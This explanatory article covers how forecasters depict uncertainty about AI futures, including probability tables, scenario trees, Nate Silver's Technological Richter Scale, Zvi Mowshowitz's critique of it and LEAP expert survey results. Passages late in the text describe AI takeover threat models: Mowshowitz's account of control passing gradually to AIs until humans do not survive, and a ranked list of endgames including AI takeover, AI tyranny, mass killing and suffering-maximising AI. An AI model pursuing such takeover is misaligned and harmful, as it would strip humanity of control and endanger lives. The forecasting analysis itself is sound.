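# Representing uncertainty over AI futures with maps, scenario trees and probability visualisations

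## What does a picture of AI futures contain?

People who forecast the effects of advanced artificial intelligence often draw what they believe. Some draw a chart with one axis for how much AI changes the world and another for whether the change is welcome. Others draw trees of questions, maps of named scenarios, or curves that spread probability over years. The drawings help forecasters check their own reasoning and compare it with other people's.

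Every picture of AI futures contains a list of possible futures, called its outcome set, and most also give each future a probability. The probabilities add up to 100% only if the outcomes do not overlap and none is missing. If a list contains only "AI cures most diseases" and "AI causes mass unemployment", its outcomes overlap because both could happen, and it is incomplete because it leaves out the possibility that neither happens.

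### What the percentages mean

The percentages in these pictures are degrees of belief, which measure how confident a particular person is. Nobody can count how often advanced AI has turned out well, because it will arrive once or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes this sense of "probability" from two others, the support that a body of evidence gives to a claim and the physical chance that, say, a radium atom decays.

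Philosophers usually measure a degree of belief with a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 20 pence, her probability for the event is 20%. This method is awkward for catastrophes, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. Philosophers therefore usually ask what price she considers fair, whether or not she would actually bet.

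The betting price also explains why a forecaster's probabilities must be consistent with the rules of arithmetic. Suppose she gives 50% to a good future and 30% to a mixed one, but only 70% to "good or mixed". An opponent can sell her a ticket that pays £1 if the future is good and another that pays £1 if it is mixed, for 80 pence together, and buy from her a £1 ticket on "good or mixed" for 70 pence. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and she loses 10 pence. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person whose beliefs follow the probability rules is safe from it.

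Some people doubt that such numbers mean anything without data behind them. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for an early web tool on AI timelines, responds with the example of a pedestrian who looks left and right for cars when she steps off the kerb but does not look up for falling anvils. She has no anvil statistics, yet she plainly treats cars as more probable. The example establishes that people hold comparative beliefs and act on them, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone's belief is 20% rather than 12%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a person may find a whole range of prices for a bet acceptable, or none. A picture with one probability per outcome leaves out that vagueness.

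### One forecaster's beliefs

The rest of this explanation uses an invented forecaster as an example. She gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2050, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives by then, she gives a 50% chance of a good outcome, 20% of a mixed one and 30% of a catastrophic one. If it doesn't, she gives these outcomes 50%, 45% and 5%, respectively.

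Each of those six figures is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Multiplying 60% by 50% gives 30%, the probability she assigns to AI coming and the outcome being good. Doing this for all six combinations gives her joint distribution.

| | Good | Mixed | Catastrophic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 60% |
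| No transformative AI by 2050 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 40% |
| Total | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |

The totals in the bottom row and right-hand column are called marginal distributions because they sit in the margins of the table. Each gives the probabilities of one feature, summed over all values of the other.

The definition of conditional probability runs the calculation backwards:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

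So the probability of catastrophe given AI is 18/60, or 30%, the figure she started with. The probability that AI came, given a catastrophe, is 18/20, or 90%. People easily confuse these two probabilities.

Her table also shows how much a headline probability can depend on its exact wording. Asked "What is your probability of an AI catastrophe?", she could reasonably answer 18% (AI comes and things go catastrophically) or 30% (catastrophe if AI comes). If she listened carelessly, she might answer 20% (catastrophe of any origin). All three answers are consistent with the same beliefs. Even the 18% covers any catastrophe that follows AI's arrival, whether or not AI caused it, because her table has no column for causes.

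She gives a good outcome a 50% probability whether or not AI comes, so in her estimates the two are independent. Within the other 50%, she thinks AI makes catastrophic futures more likely and mixed ones less likely.

### The same belief in four drawings

Drawn as a tree, her belief starts from one point and splits into two branches marked 60% and 40%. Each of those splits into three, marked with the conditional probabilities, and the six joint probabilities appear at the tips. The tree shows the order in which she reasoned, and a critic who accepts everything except the 30% can find that branch and change it. But the branches are all equally thick, so only the printed numbers show how likely each one is. No single point on the tree represents "catastrophe", so a reader has to add the figures at two tips on different branches to get her 20%.

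In a grid of 100 squares, each square represents one percentage point of probability. In this example, the six left-hand columns stand for futures with AI and the four right-hand columns for futures without it. On the left, five rows are good, two are mixed and three are catastrophic. On the right, five rows are good, four and a half are mixed, and the remaining two squares, in the bottom row, are catastrophic. Readers can find the joint probabilities and the totals by counting squares. The grid does not show the order of reasoning. It also cannot show anything smaller than a percentage point, which matters to a forecaster who puts some disaster at 0.3%.

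The square divided by area looks much like the grid without its small squares. A vertical cut gives the left column 60% of the width, and a horizontal cut through each column makes the heights of its blocks equal to the conditional probabilities. Each block's area, its width times its height, is therefore its joint probability. *Square visualization of probabilities on two events*, written for the mathematics site Arbital, explains why such a square shows some conditional probabilities more clearly than others. The probability of catastrophe given AI is the height of a block. The probability of AI given catastrophe is harder to see, because a reader must compare the area of one block with the combined area of two blocks of different heights.

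Rogstad (2016), in *Does this actually work for*, asked on the same site why a straight line divides one event in the square while a jagged line divides the other, and whether the jagged line could be straightened. Making the first cut on the other feature straightens it. The forecaster's square would then have three columns, 50%, 30% and 20% wide for good, mixed and catastrophic, with AI filling 60%, 40% and 90% of their heights, and the line between AI and no AI would be jagged. Both lines run straight only where the features are independent. In her original square, the lower edge of "good" runs level across both columns at the halfway mark because a good outcome is independent of AI. That independence is harder to see in the tree or at a glance in the table.

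The single stacked bar has three segments, 50%, 30% and 20% long. It shows the totals at a glance and is small enough for several forecasters' bars to fit side by side, but it omits everything about AI. A second forecaster might give transformative AI by 2050 only a 20% chance but be certain that it would be catastrophic. If it doesn't arrive by then, this forecaster expects a good future with 62.5% probability and a mixed one with 37.5%. The resulting bar is identical to the first, even though the two forecasters would disagree about nearly every question of AI policy.

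Böcherer-Linder and Eichler (2017), in *The Impact of Visualizing Nested Sets*, tested drawings like these on puzzles about medical tests, flowers and clothes. They gave 148 students either a tree or an area-divided square and asked them for proportions. The two groups did equally well on four questions that followed the tree's branches, with 3.46 right on average. Students with the square did better on the one question that cut across the branches, which asked how many of the red flowers were carnations. That question has the same form as asking how much of the forecaster's probability of catastrophe involves AI.

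In a larger experiment, reported in *How to Improve Performance in Bayesian Inference Tasks*, Böcherer-Linder and Eichler (2019) set 688 students problems of this backwards kind and gave each student one of five displays. Students with a plain table of counts solved 69.0% of the problems, compared with 63.9% for those with an array of countable icons, which is similar to the grid of 100 squares, and 56.5% for those with the area-divided square. Students with a tree solved 32.2%. Those with a "double tree", which adds the missing branches so that the totals have their own points, solved 50.8%.

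The researchers expected people to do better with the square than with the table, but people did better with the table. Drawing areas to scale therefore did not help them calculate. However, participants had to give an exact fraction, and someone looking at a picture of AI futures more often wants a rough sense of size, which the experiment did not measure. The result for the tree is harder to dismiss. Trees are among the most common ways to draw beliefs about AI, and they give little help to a reader who wants to reason from an outcome back to its likely causes.

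### Where the practice came from

Futurists described AI futures as stories long before they used probability distributions. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) made an early attempt to change this with *The Uncertain Future*, an interactive web tool that a small team built mainly in the summer of 2008 and announced in December 2009. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) argued that forecasters need to consider a great number of scenarios because so many variables are in play, yet the best-known futurists each concentrated on one. It also drew on psychological research suggesting that even experts place too much confidence in a specific scenario they can easily picture. The paper proposed replacing the single storyline with probability distributions over many variables at once.

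A user of the tool answered four groups of questions: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it will take if business goes on as usual, what happens if a nuclear war or another catastrophe interrupts the research, and what happens if methods of boosting human brains speed it up. For most quantities the user set a best guess and a spread around it, and the tool turned these into a log-normal curve, a hump with a long tail towards high values. That shape suits a quantity uncertain by orders of magnitude, such as the computing power needed to imitate a brain. The tool then simulated the future from the user's beliefs until AI arrived, a catastrophe struck or the year reached 2070, and drew the resulting distribution over futures.

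Rayhawk and colleagues wrote that many users turned out to have put only a minority of their probability on the "mainline" story, the one they would have told if asked what will happen. They gave no counts, but simple arithmetic makes the claim plausible. Someone who answers five independent questions, with 80% on the favourite answer to each, puts only about 33% on the story in which all five favourites come true.

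The Uncertain Future relied heavily on the assumption of independence, as its makers acknowledged. It treated a user's uncertainty about each variable as separate from the rest, although one discovery could shift several. If imitating a brain requires copying every neuron, for example, both the hardware and the scanning technology will be harder to develop than hoped. Faster or slower technological progress in general would shift variables across the board. The makers concluded that the model probably gave too little weight to the extremes, very early AI and long stagnation. In terms of the forecaster's table, marginal distributions alone do not determine a joint distribution. The second forecaster's bar had the same problem on a smaller scale.

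Trees followed within a few years. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, included some simple probability trees in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a series of posts about AI strategy on the discussion forum LessWrong. The first gave illustrative probabilities for which of five transformative events would happen first: 52% for "unfriendly" AI (AI whose goals clash with human ones), 35% for some other sort of doom, 7% for the emulation of a whole human brain in software, 1% for friendly AI and 5% for anything else. Muehlhauser suggested extending the tree to include what would lead up to the event and what would follow it, then testing which inputs changed the outcome most.

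A later tree in the same post split the outcomes by whether there had been a "private push", in which a safety-minded actor outside government invests $30 billion or more in brain emulation within 30 years. One reader pointed out that the probabilities on the branches that assumed a push should have summed to one, as should those on the branches that assumed no push, but they did not. The reader suggested either relabelling the figures as joint probabilities or adding a branch point for the push with its own probability.

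The invented forecaster could easily make this mistake by writing 30%, 12% and 18% on branches labelled "given AI". Those figures add to 60%, which is right for joint probabilities, but conditional ones should add to 100%. Adding up each set of branches takes a few seconds and catches the error. Other readers worried about whether a tree full of made-up probabilities helps anyone, which this check can't settle.

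### The choices every maker faces

Anyone who draws a picture of AI futures has to decide which outcomes to distinguish, what the axes measure, when the forecast ends, whose probabilities to use, and how to show those probabilities.

The invented forecaster has three kinds of outcome and Muehlhauser's first tree had five. The *Singularity Possibilities Map*, an interactive questionnaire from 2026, has about 20 questions leading to 28 outcomes in 13 families. A longer list gives more detail about each future but makes each one look unlikely, and dividing the bad futures more finely than the good ones fills the page with bad ones. A short list can leave outcomes out. Understanding Uncertainty's *Visualising uncertainty* charts bookmakers' odds for the 24 highest-rated players in the 2011 Wimbledon men's singles. The odds are rescaled to total 100%, which implicitly gives every other player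 no chance. That omission is harmless, but leaving "something else" out of a picture of AI futures is harder to excuse because nobody knows all the possible outcomes.

The axes determine which comparison a reader makes first. The forecaster's table sets the arrival of AI against the quality of the outcome, whereas Nate Silver's chart sets the size of the change against its desirability. A tree has no measured axis. Its branches run from left to right in the order of the questions, which a reader may mistake for the order of events.

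The probabilities in a picture of AI futures depend on its deadline. The forecaster's table puts AI that arrives in 2051 in the "no" row, along with AI that never arrives, while Joe Carlsmith's chain of six claims, which *AI Probability Trees* summarises, uses a deadline of 2070. Two people with identical beliefs would report different figures if they used these different deadlines. The probabilities also depend on when the outcome is judged, which makers often leave unstated. If AI arrives in 2049, is a blessing until 2060 and is a disaster afterwards, the forecaster's table doesn't specify which column that future belongs in.

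The maker of a picture can enter their own probabilities, collect experts' estimates, or let readers supply theirs. The Uncertain Future combined the last two by showing expert views beside the boxes in which users drew their own. This biases users' answers, because people shift their guesses towards any number they have just seen. The Uncertain Future warned users that if they started from the default settings, they would probably adjust too little. The same caution applies to any map with sliders, because every slider needs a starting position.

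Finally, a picture can show probability by position along a scale, by area, by the density of dots or shading, by colour, or by a printed number. The *Map of AI futures*, an interactive flowchart, prints the total probability of reaching each box inside the box and the conditional probabilities on the lines between boxes. Numbers are exact but give no feeling for size. Area gives that feeling only if the areas make up a visible whole. A tree map of the Wimbledon odds, a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, lets a reader judge a player's share of the total. When the same odds are shown as a cloud of names in different type sizes, a reader can see that one player is more likely to win than another, but not how likely either is.

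*Visualizing Uncertainty About the Future* (2011), a review in *Science*, found limited evidence on how people process different displays, so makers have little experimental guidance when choosing one. It also noted that the effectiveness of some graphics depends on how comfortable the audience is with numbers. Colour can be ambiguous in pictures of AI futures. Makers tend to use it to show desirability, with green for good and red for catastrophic, so readers may not know whether pale red means that an outcome is mildly bad or just improbable.

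## How can one chart show both how much AI changes and whether the change is good?

A chart can avoid the ambiguity of colour by giving desirability its own axis. Nate Silver, a statistician best known for forecasting elections, drew such a chart for *On the Edge* (2024), his book about professional risk-takers. The vertical axis measures how much AI changes the world, and the horizontal axis runs from very good on the left to very bad on the right. Silver placed more marks on the combinations he thinks are more likely, so the chart shows his joint probability distribution over impact and desirability.

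### The Technological Richter Scale

The vertical axis is Silver's Technological Richter Scale (TRS), which he modelled on the earthquake scale Charles Richter created in 1935. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Silver's account of all ten levels in his blog post *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024).

| Level | What reaches it | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea that never leaves its owner's head | A half-formed thought in the shower |
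| 2 | An idea someone uses but doesn't spread | A family's own way of brining chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters some official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | A product on sale, or rights that a buyer acquires |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, the top brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year, with some effects outside its own field | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
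| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disrupting the whole of society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position, or another "technological singularity" |

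Silver took two properties from earthquakes. The scale is logarithmic, so each level has ten times the impact of the level below, and inventions become about ten times rarer with each level up. The labels "year", "decade" and "century" follow that pattern. Silver thinks there are no more than about ten inventions on level 9. If there are eight, there should be about 80 on level 8 and 800 on level 7.

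Silver gives no unit of impact, so nobody can check whether agriculture mattered ten times as much as electricity. People disagree even about familiar inventions. Silver puts the microwave oven at 6 and blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. Mowshowitz moved blockchain down to a low 6 at best after it lost heavily to various level 6 inventions in a poll he ran. The scale is logarithmic, so a difference of one level means a tenfold difference in impact. Forecasts of where AI will stand in several decades can hardly be more exact than ratings of technologies that already exist.

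Silver puts nuclear weapons on level 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, even though he concedes that they have little obvious effect on daily life inside a superpower. He is therefore counting what a technology might do as well as what it has done. A forecaster who applied the same rule to AI could place it on level 9 merely because it might be dangerous.

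### How the marks spread

A reader can count the marks on such a chart as they would count the squares in a 100-square grid. If a forecaster puts 40 of her 100 marks in the row for level 8, she gives that level a 40% chance. If 30 of those 40 are on the good side, she thinks AI has a 75% chance of turning out well if that level occurs.

Silver's marks move toward the extremes as impact grows. Moderate outcomes are plausible at the lower levels, but at level 10 he expects AI to be either very good or very bad, with equal probability. Averaging the level 10 marks would hide this split, because the average falls in the neutral middle of the row, where he places almost no probability.

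Part of this shape follows from the definitions. Human extinction could not be on the same level as credit cards, so the worst cells at the lower levels have to be empty. Silver gives AI taking control from humans as an example of level 10, and a change on that scale could hardly leave people indifferent. The even split doesn't follow from the definitions, though, and history is little guide to it. Most people would probably call four of the five inventions on level 9 beneficial, but no invention has yet reached level 10, so Silver's 50% is a judgement made without a precedent.

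In the top row, the 50% chance of a very bad outcome is conditional on AI reaching level 10. The overall probability of reaching level 10 and getting a very bad outcome is half the probability Silver gives to level 10.

The levels on Silver's scale have no dates. One reader commented under Mowshowitz's post that AI might well transform the world, but not in this century. The scale alone cannot distinguish that belief from the expectation of transformation next year. Silver added timing in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*. He gave a 25% chance that AI "blows our socks off" fairly soon, a 25% chance that it does so over one to three decades, and a 50% chance that it matters more than the internet or the car but does not fundamentally reshape human dynamics across most fields.

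Those odds cover only impact. In the interview, Silver did not assign the "socks off" cases to levels. Treating both as level 10 and applying the chart's even split gives a 25% chance of a very bad outcome, but he did not do that calculation there.

### Where Mowshowitz would move the marks

Mowshowitz accepts that outcomes polarise at the highest levels of impact but would redraw much of the rest of Silver's chart. He would raise the line that marks the level of impact AI has already passed. Writing in 2024, when GPT-4 was still a leading model, he thought AI was already certain to reach 8.0 eventually, even without major improvements, because costs would fall and people would learn to use what they had. He was very confident of improvements that would take it to about 8.5. When he asked on Twitter how advanced models would have to become to matter as much as the internet, only 45% of respondents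 agreed with him that the GPT-5 generation would be enough.

He finds the chart too pessimistic at level 8. If AI stops there, he gives at least a 70% chance of an outcome at the extreme good end. His one worry is that AI at this level might enable a highly disruptive technology with no defence against it. For level 7, which he considers no longer possible, he would have given at least a 90% chance of a substantially good or better outcome.

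He objects more to having a row for level 9 than to where the marks are placed in it. He thinks AI as important as agriculture or the printing press could probably help build something more intelligent than humans, which he counts as level 10, so he struggles to imagine AI reaching level 9 and staying there. If it did, he would guess that Silver's spread from good to bad is reasonable.

At level 10, Mowshowitz thinks the odds of a good outcome are worse than even. He argues that once people create systems smarter than themselves, companies and countries will compete, and any that refuse to hand decisions to AI will lose to those that agree. Control will pass to the AIs step by step, even if each of them does what its owner wants. Humans will no longer be able to earn resources in the market or compete for power, and probably will not survive for long. The good outcomes he can picture usually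 require several things to go better than he expects, and much of his remaining hope is that he has misunderstood something important.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* argued that the same starting point supports the opposite conclusion. If everyone has highly capable AI that does what they want, they also have almost unlimited cheap intellectual labour, which could produce enormous abundance. The reader saw no strong default in either direction. That view is closer to Silver's even split, although the chart's marks look the same whether 50% expresses ignorance or finely balanced evidence.

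Mowshowitz's changes tie desirability to impact more closely than Silver does. He makes futures below level 10 better and those at level 10 worse, so most of the danger is in a single row. Someone with this view can largely predict how bad the outcome will be from how far they expect AI to go.

### Two reasons not to worry

People who are relaxed about AI may expect its effects to be small, or to be large and good. The chart distinguishes these beliefs, which a single probability of catastrophe cannot do.

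Suppose Ann and Ben each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and both think it could happen only at level 10. Ann gives level 10 a 10% chance and thinks half of those futures are good and half are catastrophic. Ben gives level 10 a 50% chance and thinks nine in ten of those futures are good. If each has 100 marks to place, Ann puts five on the left of the top row for good futures and five on the right for catastrophic ones, while Ben puts 45 on the left and five on the right.

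New evidence would affect Ann's and Ben's forecasts differently. If a run of breakthroughs raises each person's probability of level 10 by 30 percentage points, Ann's probability of catastrophe rises from 5% to 20%, while Ben's rises only to 8%. Research showing that powerful AI is harder to control than expected would affect Ben's forecast more, because it depends much more on powerful AI going well.

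In *Book Review*, his longer discussion of *On the Edge*, Mowshowitz argues that many and perhaps most disagreements about existential risk from AI are really disagreements about what AI will be able to do. In his experience, people who expect things to be fine mostly resemble Ann. He wants them to say openly that they expect about an 8 and would be very worried by a 9 or more, so that the debate can focus on the question whose answer would bring the two sides closer together. These claims are his impressions as a participant in the debate, and he cites no survey to support them.

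*Book review*, a different review of the book on LessWrong, puts numbers on the same division. Sceptics expect AI to reach at most 8 this century, worriers expect about 10, and "approximately nobody" expects it to fall between 8.5 and 9.5 in the next few decades. If that were right, a chart of everyone's pooled beliefs would have a gap across the middle of its upper half.

### What a logarithmic axis does to averages

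Anyone summarising a forecast on the impact axis in one number has to choose whether to average the levels or the impacts they represent. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to level 7 and level 9. Her average level is 8. But if each level has ten times the impact of the one below, and level 7 represents 10 million units, then level 9 represents 1 billion. The average impact is 505 million units, which corresponds to about level 8.7.

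In general, for probabilities p and levels L:

average level = sum of (p × L)

level of the average impact = log₁₀ of the sum of (p × 10^L)

The second figure is always higher unless the forecaster is certain of one level. In this example, the level 9 possibility contributes 99% of the average impact. The average level is a fair description of the middle of her beliefs, but the average impact is more useful for decisions whose stakes grow with the size of the change, such as how much to spend preparing for it.

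Anyone who judges the chart by eye faces the same difficulty. The rows are evenly spaced and every mark is the same size, but a mark on level 10 represents a hundred times the impact of a mark on level 8.

The figure of 8.7 depends on Silver's factor of ten, which he chose by analogy with earthquake magnitudes. Even for earthquakes, the factor depends on what is measured: one step of magnitude means ten times the ground motion but about 32 times the energy. The forecaster's average impact would be at level 8.8 with a factor of 32, and at 8.3 if each level were double the one below. The average level is 8 whatever the factor, because it treats neighbouring levels as equally far apart. If the levels are only a ranking, neither average has a clear meaning.

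### The survey version

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute, turned Silver's impact axis into a survey question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly surveys. They include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Members of the public and superforecasters, generalists with strong measured records of accuracy, answer the same surveys. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

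LEAP added a deadline to Silver's scale by asking its panelists how likely AI was to reach various levels of the TRS by 2040. Each panelist divided 100% among the levels. Murphy and colleagues report averages for questions of this kind because medians need not add up to 100%. If one panelist is certain of level 8, another of level 9 and a third of level 10, the median probability of every level is zero, but the average for each of those three levels is a third. However, an average of 11% for level 10 could mean that every expert gives it 11%, or that 11% of them are certain of it and the rest rule it out.

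In the first survey, in the summer of 2025, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium" (level 9 or above), while the public gave 22%. The blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) also reports that the median expert expected a technology of the century, and that experts gave a 15% chance that AI would be no more than a technology of the year. The experts' remaining 53% covers levels 7 and 8.

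LEAP repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%, which the institute calls near-identical.

The two groups differ more on a logarithmic scale. With Silver's factor of ten, the experts' average impact is about level 9.1, a full level above their average level, and four fifths of it comes from the 11% they put on level 10. The superforecasters' average impact is about level 9.0. In units of impact, the experts' average is almost a quarter higher, nearly all because they put 2.5 percentage points more on level 10. People also find those last few points the hardest part of a forecast to estimate, so the average impact is unreliable.

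The institute measured change by comparing the answers of people who took both surveys. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level.

A rise of 0.20 in the mean can come from very different changes in the forecasts. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 produces it, and so does moving 10 points from level 8 to level 10, but the second change adds 55 times as much to the average impact. The share of matched experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from level 7 (38%) to level 8 (43%). At least for the superforecasters, much of the movement seems to have been from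 level 7, the technology of the decade, to level 8, the technology of the century.

The 24% on level 9 looks like a problem for the claim that approximately nobody expects AI to land between 8.5 and 9.5. It is weaker evidence than it seems. An expert whose best guess is 8 may put a quarter of her probability on 9 simply because she is unsure, and the published averages do not reveal how many experts thought level 9 the most likely. The deadline matters too. Mowshowitz doubts that AI could reach level 9 and stop, but AI on its way to level 10 might well be passing through level 9 in 2040. What the figure does show is that experts take the row seriously as a description of the world on that date. (LEAP's separate question about the speed of AI progress had a wording problem, which *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out, but it did not affect the TRS question.)

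### Asking about good and bad separately

The same 2026 survey asked whether AI's overall effect would be positive or negative, but the results can't be used for Silver's horizontal axis. This question was about the United States over the next 20 years, whereas the impact question was about human society by 2040. The published results are also shares of people who predicted a somewhat or very positive effect, not probabilities. If every expert thought a positive effect was 60% likely, all of them might choose "positive", and the share would be 100%.

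| Group | Mean level in 2025 | Mean level in 2026 | Share predicting a positive effect on the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 69.8% |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 42.0% |

Superforecasters expect slightly less impact than experts and are more positive about it, but the public expects the least impact and is the least positive. The public's answers seem to conflict with Mowshowitz's view that AI stuck at level 7 would almost certainly be good. Either the public disagrees with him about modest AI, or it is worried about the minority of futures in which AI goes further. We can't tell which from the two sets of answers.

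The survey also shows how much detail a single axis from good to bad loses, which is a problem with value scales in general. Among experts, 72.7% expected AI to make people better at solving problems and 58.3% expected it to make them better at difficult decisions, but 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. An expert who expects all three still has to choose one position between good and bad.

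Later surveys also asked about harms and benefits separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* introduces Wave 9, in which panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any source and then directly from AI. Wave 10 covered benefits, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the changes that rapid progress could bring. These questions define good and bad outcomes more precisely than "positive" does, but they do not link those outcomes to levels of the TRS.

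### Why the totals cannot rebuild the chart

Even if LEAP had asked for probabilities of both impact and desirability, for the same place and period, the answers would be two marginal distributions, which would not determine the joint distribution. The marginal distributions in The Uncertain Future had the same limitation.

The invented forecaster gives catastrophe a 30% chance if transformative AI comes by 2050. A colleague could agree with every total in her table and hold these beliefs:

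| | Good | Mixed | Catastrophic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 30% | 18% | 12% | 60% |
| No transformative AI by 2050 | 20% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| Total | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |

The colleague puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% both with AI (12/60) and without it (8/40). He therefore thinks that AI makes no difference to the danger, while she thinks that it raises the danger from 5% to 30%. Yet they would give identical answers to a survey that asked separately about AI's arrival and the quality of the future.

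The totals still limit the probability of catastrophe given AI to between zero and a third. The joint probability of AI and catastrophe cannot exceed 20%, the total probability of catastrophe, and 20% is a third of the 60% probability of AI. The joint probability can be zero, because the whole 20% could fall within the 40% without AI.

The limits don't help with LEAP's figures, even if we generously treat the experts' 57.5% as the probability of a positive outcome by 2040. The 11% on level 10 could fall entirely within that 57.5% or entirely within the remaining 42.5%. The chance that AI at level 10 would be good could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, which is compatible with both Silver's even split and Mowshowitz's gloomier odds.

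Larger grids leave more numbers unknown. A chart with four levels of impact and five degrees of desirability has 20 cells, and a forecaster has to supply 19 numbers because the cells add up to 100%. The row totals provide three of these and the column totals four, which leaves 12 unknown. To get them, researchers would have to ask panelists how desirable they expect the outcome to be at each level, assuming that AI reaches it. These questions would add a lot to a survey that already takes 44 minutes. But much of the argument between Silver and Mowshowitz concerns the top row, which would need only one extra question, about how likely the result is to be good if AI reaches level 10 by 2040.

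## How do these pictures decide which outcomes count as good or bad?

A forecaster who estimates how likely AI at level 10 is to be good still has to decide what "good" means. People who make these pictures show that judgement in four main ways: colouring outcomes like traffic lights, sorting them into ordered bins, ranking them from best to worst, or placing them on a numerical value axis.

Traffic-light colours require two boundaries, one between green and amber and one between amber and red. They hide any difference in value between two outcomes of the same colour. Ordered bins work the same way but usually have more boundaries. A ranking puts every outcome above or below every other but doesn't show how far apart they are. A value axis shows both the order and the size of each gap.

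Some axes look numerical but have no unit. Silver's axis runs from very good to very bad. Doom or Bloom's interactive chart, *How will AI change our future?*, places public figures on an axis between "Doom" and "Bloom". A reader can see that one portrait is twice as far from the middle as another, but can't work out from the labels what that means.

### When the distances matter

Ranking the outcomes is sometimes enough to make a choice. The invented forecaster gives a good outcome a 50% chance with or without transformative AI, but AI shifts 25 percentage points of probability from "mixed" to "catastrophic". Anyone who shares her probabilities and prefers mixed futures to catastrophic ones should prefer the future without transformative AI, however much worse they think catastrophe is.

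Suppose she becomes more hopeful and now thinks AI would raise the chance of a good outcome to 65%. She scores good futures at 100 and catastrophic ones at 0, but can't decide whether a mixed future deserves 50 or 20. Each row's expected value is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability.

| | Good | Mixed | Catastrophic | Expected value if mixed = 50 | Expected value if mixed = 20 |
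|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With transformative AI | 65% | 5% | 30% | 67.5 | 66 |
| Without it | 50% | 45% | 5% | 72.5 | 59 |

Moving "mixed" from 50 to 20 on the axis widens its gap from good and narrows its gap from catastrophic. Good still ranks above mixed, and mixed above catastrophic, but the other gamble is now better. The two gambles are equal when a mixed future is worth 37.5, so she can't choose between them until she knows whether she values it above or below that.

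Stretching the whole axis evenly, or sliding it up or down, has no such effect, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two cities is warmer on average. So for distances on the axis to be meaningful, its maker only has to set the relative sizes of the gaps. To call one future "twice as good" as another, the maker must also choose a zero point.

### Twelve endgames in order

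The LessWrong post *Ranking the endgames of AI development* contains one of the most carefully specified rankings. Its author listed every ending that seemed sensible, then wrote the assumptions behind each as a tree of yes-or-no questions and checked whether the tree covered every possible world.

The eleven questions include whether a disaster sets technology back so far that it has not recovered in 100 years, and whether anyone creates artificial superintelligence (ASI), which outperforms all humans at all cognitive tasks. Two others are whether researchers solve technical alignment, so that an AI keeps a human preference in unfamiliar situations with a known probability above 90%, and whether someone accidentally flips a minus sign in training, so that the AI pursues the opposite of what people want. Two more are whether AI takes permanent control of the planet's resources and, if so,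 whether the population falls by more than 99.9% in the next century. Three questions concern how society uses AI, namely whether it serves only its creators, whether ten or fewer companies control it, and whether society values the welfare of animals and possibly sentient AIs.

The last two are tests of value. A world passes "Value Net Positive" if more than half of its humans, when informed and not drugged or similarly manipulated, would prefer being alive to being dead. It passes "Humans better off than today" if living there would on average be preferable to living in 2025.

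| Rank | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASI Eutopia | Society sets the AI's values and respects other conscious beings |
| 2 | Decentralised ASI | Many people or groups control a superintelligence |
| 3 | No ASI | Humanity chooses not to build it, or cannot |
| 4 | Semi-Aligned ASI | Society sets the AI's values, but only humans benefit |
| 5 | ASI Aligned to Creators | A company or government has nearly sole control |
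| 6 | Misaligned AI without Takeover | AI has the wrong goals but does not seize power |
| 7 | AI Takeover with positive externalities | AI rules, and humans do well |
| 8 | AI Tyranny | AI rules, and humans live worse than today |
| 9 | Major Catastrophe | A disaster destroys much of civilisation |
| 10 | Everyone dies | AI kills nearly all humans |
| 11 | S-Risk | AI keeps humans alive who would prefer to die |
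| 12 | Hyper risk | AI deliberately maximises human suffering |

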